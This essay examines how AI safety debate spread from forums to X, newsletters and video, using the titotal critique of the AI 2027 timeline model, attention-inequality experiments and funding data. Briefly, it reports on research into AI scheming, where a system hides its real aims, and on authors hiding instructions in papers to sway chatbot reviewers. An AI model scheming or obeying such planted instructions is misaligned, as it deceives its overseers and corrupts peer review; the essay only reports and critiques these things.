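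Fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. After further corrections, some of them prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the simpler model's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors also added a warning to the forecast that it relied heavily on intuitive judgement, and a note to the website that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

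They moved further from titotal on the main objection, and now thought they should have given the superexponential curve more than 45%. They argued that an AI better than people at everything could finish a task of any length, so its horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen through steady doubling. This is a reasonable argument that growth will speed up eventually, but it gives little evidence about whether the speed-up had begun by 2025 or whether 10% per doubling is the right amount.

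titotal had raised a related problem on LessWrong. Late in the curve, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, too short a time for computing power, data or staff to change much. In January 2026, titotal thought METR's simple exponential had held up better than the accelerating curve, and said the authors still needed to test their new model against real data.

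### Forums and newsletters in the exchange

Both long documents appeared in newsletters, but much of the argument between them took place on the forums. Kokotajlo also replied on titotal's Substack, where titotal posted the same response as on LessWrong. One reader commenting on *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* on LessWrong called the mistaken graph deceptive. Lifland explained that he had planned to replace it with a real run of the model before the launch but had run out of time. EA Forum readers mostly discussed whether anyone should base plans on such a model. Someone who followed only one of the two threads would have missed a good part of the exchange.

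Newsletter writers also responded to titotal's critique. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply cross-posted from Substack to the EA Forum, praised titotal's work but defended the use of imperfect forecasts. Its author had previously explored the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because that growth looked suspicious, but hadn't noticed how strangely the curve behaved. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the critique at length in his newsletter post *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He agreed that the model needed more uncertainty, but thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics.

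In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's essay *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a reader asked whether anyone who reviewed *AI 2027* before publication had raised titotal's objections. One of the model's authors said no. The team had sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received later drafts of the scenario, but almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. The write-up had taken perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario. A journal article would rarely contain such an admission, and it came out here because a reader could ask the team directly.

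I think this case shows that a forum can still keep a dispute in one place when the main texts appear elsewhere, if people copy them there. But the case was unusually favourable, because *AI 2027* was famous, its authors had advertised payments for good criticism, and titotal was already well known on the EA Forum. An obscure preprint with the same bug might never have attracted anyone willing to run its code backwards.

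### Were the forums good critics?

An article in Transformer describes AI safety as a field in which researchers, funders and AI company staff often share offices, homes and friends, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it tests. The article argues that people in such a small circle can mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can come to dominate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, calling the recent enthusiasm for it misguided and blaming the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers.

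*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which Transformer quotes, applies the charge to research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from people. It compares this work with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists' hopes influenced what they saw. The paper points out that most claims of scheming come from "a small set of overlapping authors" who already expected very powerful AI soon and may therefore read too much into ambiguous behaviour. It takes the risk seriously and calls for better evidence of it. The criticism is a reason to check such experiments carefully, but it doesn't show which results are wrong.

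The *AI 2027* case partly supports the charge. *AI 2027* said that hundreds of people had reviewed its text, yet the model's worst faults still got through. But the reviewers weren't all insiders, and the faults were missed because hardly anyone had read the model. titotal's later critique was well received on the forums. It got 286 karma on the EA Forum, although titotal claims to be "a physicist, not a Rationalist" and was attacking one of the community's most celebrated works. Mowshowitz noted that it had 273 on LessWrong by the time he wrote, more than any of his own posts had received. The votes also brought the critique listeners through LessWrong's podcast.

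Formal review might not have done better. Transformer reports that reviewing technical papers for computer science conferences is hard, unpaid work, and that overworked academics increasingly pass it to ChatGPT. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable chatbot reviews. Transformer credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with detailed, good-faith and fast discussions that academic venues rarely have.

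The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as proof that people who warn of AI catastrophe need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered, "This is the peer! This is the review!" Public criticism had worked, as he said, but only after a video about the scenario had millions of views. Traditional review would have required a referee to read the model before publication, and an editor could have insisted on changes. I think the best arrangement would be a paid reviewer for any technical appendix before launch and an open thread afterwards. The authors could easily have afforded this at $500 a critic.

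### Where to hold a dispute

In June 2024, a year before the critique, Nathan Young urged effective altruists to take their disagreements to the forum before X. He was writing in *Nathan Young's Quick takes* (begun in 2019) about disputes over people and organisations, not technical models, and he made an exception for crimes and sexual abuse. He compared opening a dispute on X to "jumping straight to a shooting war", and argued that someone who begins by shaming an opponent in front of strangers can't credibly claim to be open to persuasion. He also thought that both sides tend to feel like the victim on X, and that in many places it is harder than on the forum to edit a comment, see who agrees with whom, or have a mutual friend calm things down.

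His own example supports small venues in general more than it supports the forum. He objected to a speaker at Manifest, a forecasting conference, and raised it in the organisers' Discord group chat. Most users who voted agreed with him, and the speaker didn't appear, but hardly anyone else heard about it.

Sinclair Chen replied that some reasonable discussions couldn't happen on the forum because people were already fighting there. Chen had deleted a draft about racism, expecting a hostile response, and thought that complaining elsewhere could break the cycle of anger. Chen also suspected that the two disagreed partly because Young had many Twitter followers, while Chen's posts there mostly reached friends.

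Young's advice suits personal conflicts, where a larger audience usually makes people more stubborn. It would be bad advice for technical criticism if it kept the argument among people who share assumptions. titotal avoided this problem by raising errors with the authors privately and then publishing on three sites.

By August 2026, Young no longer wanted to be on the forum. It reminded him of Bible study groups he had once led, where people could in theory ask any question but everyone knew to avoid some. Lorenzo Buonanno pointed out that the year's six highest-karma posts all criticised effective altruism, and that two explicitly targeted the Centre for Effective Altruism. Young conceded that he might be wrong, since he rarely visited. The karma of those six posts is good evidence that voters reward criticism of the movement, but it doesn't show whether anyone checks the movement's technical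 work.

### Keeping track of the answers

A dispersed discussion also makes it harder to know which objections people have already answered, because no single page collects the objections and replies. titotal put a link to the authors' first response near the top of the critique, and Lifland later edited his EA Forum comment to link to the longer response. But the explanation about the reviewers is in the comments on Mowshowitz's essay, and further objections are under the LessWrong copy of *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, including one reader's complaint that the authors' account of long-term planning was loose enough to include bacteria developing resistance to antibiotics.

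Forum users gather some of the scattered criticism themselves. A commenter on Davies's *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, another attack on the scenario, directed readers to titotal's critique as the more worrying one. When the AI 2027 team released a new model in December 2025, Vasco Grilo returned to the six-month-old EA Forum thread to ask what titotal thought of it, and got an answer. X users could do the same under an old post, but few people would probably see it.

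Without that work, newcomers may repeat objections the authors have already accepted, or assume that a live dispute is over. Someone who heard only that the authors had paid titotal and corrected their model could easily conclude that they had dropped the superexponential curve.

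## Who gains and who loses visibility from the move?

titotal was already well known on the EA Forum, and one of the authors of the *AI 2027* model answered the critique within hours. An unknown writer with the same findings would first have had to persuade someone to read them.

Nobody seems to have tracked a set of safety researchers since 2022 and measured how many people saw their work each year. For most groups, the evidence is a handful of well-known cases. These make the move look less harmful than it was, because few people write about those who failed to find an audience.

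### Why open platforms can concentrate attention

Anyone can open an account on X or Substack, but an experiment with pop songs gives a reason to doubt that attention spreads more evenly there than on a moderated forum.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. A fifth of the visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world, so each had eight separate chances to become a hit.

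The researchers ran the experiment twice:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October to December 2004 | December 2004 to March 2005 |
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Order of songs in the eight worlds | Random for each visitor | Most downloaded first |
| Downloads in the eight worlds | 6,626 | 8,106 |
| Average per song in each world | 17 | 21 |

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. If *m* is a song's share of all downloads and *S* is the number of songs, then:

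$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |m_i - m_j|}{2S}$$

Four songs with 25% each give a coefficient of 0. If one song has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is 0.45.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. They were most unequal in the second run, where popular songs also appeared first. Success also became harder to predict, because a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured it by a song's popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while the rest could have almost any result.

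The comparison between the two runs is weaker than the comparisons within them. Women made up 36% of participants in the first run and 74% in the second, because the researchers had recruited from different parts of a website for teenagers. The researchers also changed the page layout for the second run. But position probably mattered, since at least half of the visitors listened to one song or none.

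*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, tested the effect of false popularity counts. The researchers reversed the popularity shown for the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

### From songs to posts

A forum's frontpage is a lot like the second run, because readers see the scores and popular posts come first. The numbers are also similar in size, since ordinary LessWrong posts averaged about 28 karma in November 2025. A few early readers can therefore make a large difference in both places. But a forum post moves down the page as it ages, which makes room for newer posts, and readers can vote a bad post down, while visitors to the music site could only ignore a bad song.

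X also displays likes and reposts, but it ranks posts separately for each user, so there is no single list for one post to dominate. This makes the experiment a poorer guide to X.

Neither run tested what happens to a band's second song. A researcher whose thread does well keeps the new followers for the next thread, and a forum user keeps the karma, so early luck can build up over years. This would make real platforms more unequal than the music site. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people hear about songs from critics, advertisers and friends.

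The forums had this problem before anyone moved to X, but the move gave writers more places to try. A post that gets little attention on LessWrong might do well as a newsletter, although the two audiences are not as separate as the eight worlds were. Readers, listeners and viewers heard about *AI 2027* from one another within weeks. Writers who can keep publishing until something succeeds also benefit most from the extra chances.

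### How large are the gaps?

No one seems to have published a count of how followers are distributed among AI safety accounts. The map of AI accounts on X leaves out anyone with more than 300,000 followers, so it can't show how far ahead the biggest accounts are. Individual figures give some idea of the range. The figures here for smaller video makers come from *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (Singh, 2026), and the newsletter Transformer has published its own total.

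| Writer or programme | Audience |
|---|---:|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Over 1,000,000 on YouTube |
| AI Species | About 300,000 on YouTube |
| Astral Codex Ten | About 125,000 by newsletter |
| AI as Normal Technology | Over 90,000 by newsletter |
| Veronica Hylak | About 35,000 on YouTube |
| Transformer | Over 11,000 by newsletter |
| Mateus De Sousa | Over 5,000 followers |

The first has about 200 times as many subscribers as the last has followers, and even the last was successful enough for someone to write about, so the typical account must be much smaller. Anyone could estimate the distribution by collecting follower counts for everyone who published a safety paper or an Alignment Forum post in a given year. Repeating the count annually would show whether the gap was growing.

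### People with an employer or a communications team

Staff at AI companies have probably gained the most visibility for the least effort, since their employer's name attracts readers and they can study models that outsiders can't. arXiv twice rejected Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking. He now leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, and podcast hosts ask him how he got there. We can't tell from his case how much the job contributed, because forum readers already admired his work. A better test would compare researchers' audiences in the years before and after they joined a company. Company staff also have to get their papers through internal review, so they may be widely known for only part of what they think.

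Organisations can buy publicity on a scale that few individual researchers could afford. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended $2.7 million for marketing and advertising at 80,000 Hours, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*. That is well over ten times what 80,000 Hours' film about *AI 2027* cost to make.

An organisation can also work with video makers to reach their audiences. Akshyae Singh ran campaigns with groups such as the Center for AI Safety before he co-founded the Frame Fellowship, which trains people who make online content about AI safety. One campaign got more than 2.5 million views through five creators. Frame has since added a track that places creators inside safety organisations. Researchers there can then reach a large audience without being good at short posts, although viewers may remember only the presenter.

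### Established writers, academics and critics

A quieter forum was little threat to Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, because their readers get their work by email. Both have also gained a say in who else gets funding. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists them among 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that expected to give away about $45 million in its first round.

Academics have the strongest figures, at least for output. Leading machine-learning conferences accepted about 16 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2022, mostly from people outside the older safety organisations. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had no shortage of students. But more papers mean more competition for readers, so the increase is weak evidence that a typical academic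 is better known than before. Academics who avoid X may well be missing out on readers.

Critics of the field's assumptions have gained visibility too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter kept growing while they argued that AI is a normal technology, although Narayanan was already a Princeton professor and interest in AI was rising everywhere. Forum voters received titotal's critique of *AI 2027* well, even though titotal had no such position. These cases show that a critic can succeed through a newsletter or on a forum, but two cases are too few to show how critics fare in general.

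### Newcomers and independent researchers

De Sousa is the clearest example of a newcomer who benefited. He joined Frame's first group in January 2026 with 1,500 followers and soon had more than 5,000. His average views per video rose from 20,000 to 200,000. Seismic, an organisation that works on public attitudes to AI, hired him. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI risk, agreed to fund his videos for a year.

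Frame chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants, and about 60% of them (six or seven people) later got funding or contracts. Singh reported these results while raising money for a second group, and nobody has compared the fellows with the applicants Frame rejected. Some fellows were already experienced. Hylak had thousands of subscribers, and Michaël Trazzi had been interviewing safety researchers for years. Success also varied within the group. The fellows made over 260 pieces that drew about 7 million views, or roughly 27,000 each, far below De Sousa's average.

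Singh argues that who tells a story matters as much as the story, because people trust speakers they can relate to. He describes the field as largely white, male and based around San Francisco, whereas half of Frame's fellows are women. This is the best argument that video opens the field to outsiders, whom a forum might instead reward for writing like everyone else.

Outsiders can quickly lose their standing, though, because forceful language that wins a general audience can also lose them the field's trust. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, the former television producer, to run its public engagement, but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. According to Transformer, he regretted the wording and said he had meant that the public would want to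 shut AI down.

Independent researchers have probably lost the most visibility, particularly those who write long, abstract arguments. These rarely work as short posts or videos, and arXiv now requires position papers in computer science to pass peer review first. Forums could bring such writers attention. A professor went on to teach from nostalgebraist's post on the logit lens, for example. LessWrong can still do this, but the field has grown well beyond it, so a successful post there makes a writer known to a smaller share of the people who matter. We have no before-and-after figures for any sizeable group of independent researchers.

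Visibility also affects who gets hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, told Transformer that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet" and takes more work to vet.

### Who pays for newsletters, journalists and videos?

Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders don't choose or review stories, and reporters disclose the connection when they write about a funder. Reporters don't have to disclose friendships, which is a gap in a field where so many people are friends.

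The newsletter Transformer has a newsroom of four and takes no advertising. Roughly 4% of Astral Codex Ten's subscribers pay for it. If the same share of Transformer's 11,000 subscribers paid $100 a year, it would earn about $44,000. That wouldn't cover one reporter's salary, so a donor effectively decides whether a newsletter like this exists.

Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, also funds reporters at other outlets. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025) advertised nine-month placements in major newsrooms with stipends of $60,000 to $80,000, or up to $110,000 for experienced people. Tarbell also gives grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual stories. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six subjects Tarbell wanted covered that summer, including the conduct of leading AI companies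 and AI's effects on work. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, FLI and Alexander's grant programme among its backers.

These arrangements caused a dispute in late 2025, after NBC News reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that FLI, which appeared in the story, had helped fund Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that editors at the host newsrooms direct the fellows' work and that Tarbell says it never does so. Some fellows have written favourably about AI or critically about Anthropic.

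Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, replied that Tarbell exerts its influence when it selects the fellows. He has a point. There is no evidence that a donor changed a story, but donors have increased the number of reporters who cover AI risk, and those reporters need researchers to quote. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* noted that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A newsroom short of money may cover a subject because someone else is paying the reporter.

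AI companies also fund journalism. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to giving the American Journalism Project another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years. OpenAI calls this part of its mission, and Tarbell's donors might say the same about their funding.

Video makers depend on donors to very different degrees. *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, Abramovitch and Chen's comparison of channels, reports that Rational Animations spent about $4.4 million, including at least $2.8 million from Coefficient Giving under its old name. The Cognitive Revolution had about $500,000 in revenue over two years, twice its production costs, so its host can ignore a donor's opinion. FLI accepts applications from creators all year but doesn't publish grant sizes. In September 2026 it gave priority to loss of control, worsening harms from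 advanced AI, and what it calls the industry's "race-to-replace". Creators who think those fears are exaggerated would presumably seek funding elsewhere.

### Have funders become the new gate?

Manifund's figures for AI safety funding as a whole show how few donors there are:

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
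| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | About 32 | About 138 |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to 54%. These percentages are rough because some money is counted twice and Coefficient's 2026 figure also covers other catastrophic risks. Most of the money goes to research and policy, not media.

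The funders overlap more than the table shows. Dustin Moskovitz is one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors. He also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is helping to pay for Lightcone Commons. A creator turned down by one fund may then apply to another that has the same donor.

Funders usually decide before the work exists, so a refusal can mean that nobody ever makes the video, whereas voters judge a finished post that anyone can still read after they reject it. Unlike a downvote, a funder's decision can also affect someone's salary, and it can depend on what that person says elsewhere. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a grant recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable.

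But donors can't stop anyone from publishing. They matter most for work that is expensive before it has an audience, such as films and reporting, and least for a newsletter that someone writes in the evenings. Small grants have also become easier to get. By November 2026 BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, and decisions in its quickest programme took five days on average. Coefficient Giving is also a major funder of BlueDot, but it doesn't choose the grant recipients.

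People who can present a convincing project still have an advantage in winning larger grants. Coefficient Giving's call for work that helps society prepare for advanced AI covers writing, video and audio, and its average grant is around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. An organisation with a grant writer is much more likely to win one of these grants than someone with a promising first video.

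### Open to whom?

The move has opened the field to people who can speak to a general audience. De Sousa could hardly have become known so quickly by posting on the Alignment Forum, and Narayanan and Kapoor didn't need its members' approval. A technical researcher with no employer or following gains much less. Posting on X is free, but learning to do it well takes time, and a company researcher may have colleagues to help with the charts, the video and the announcement.

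The forums had their own barriers to entry. They favoured people who could write long, careful posts in English and spend a weekend answering comments, and they gave more weight to early members' votes. Judging people by their short posts is as fair as judging them by their long ones if the aim is to inform the public. It is a worse way to judge research, because readers often can't check an argument in a thread as they can in a long post.

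Newcomers can fund less practice time than established organisations can. Frame tries to fix this, and its advertisement for the first group, *The Frame Fellowship*, promised flights, housing, meals and a stipend. Even so, one accepted applicant asked donors on Manifund for help with travel, accommodation and basic living costs so they could attend.
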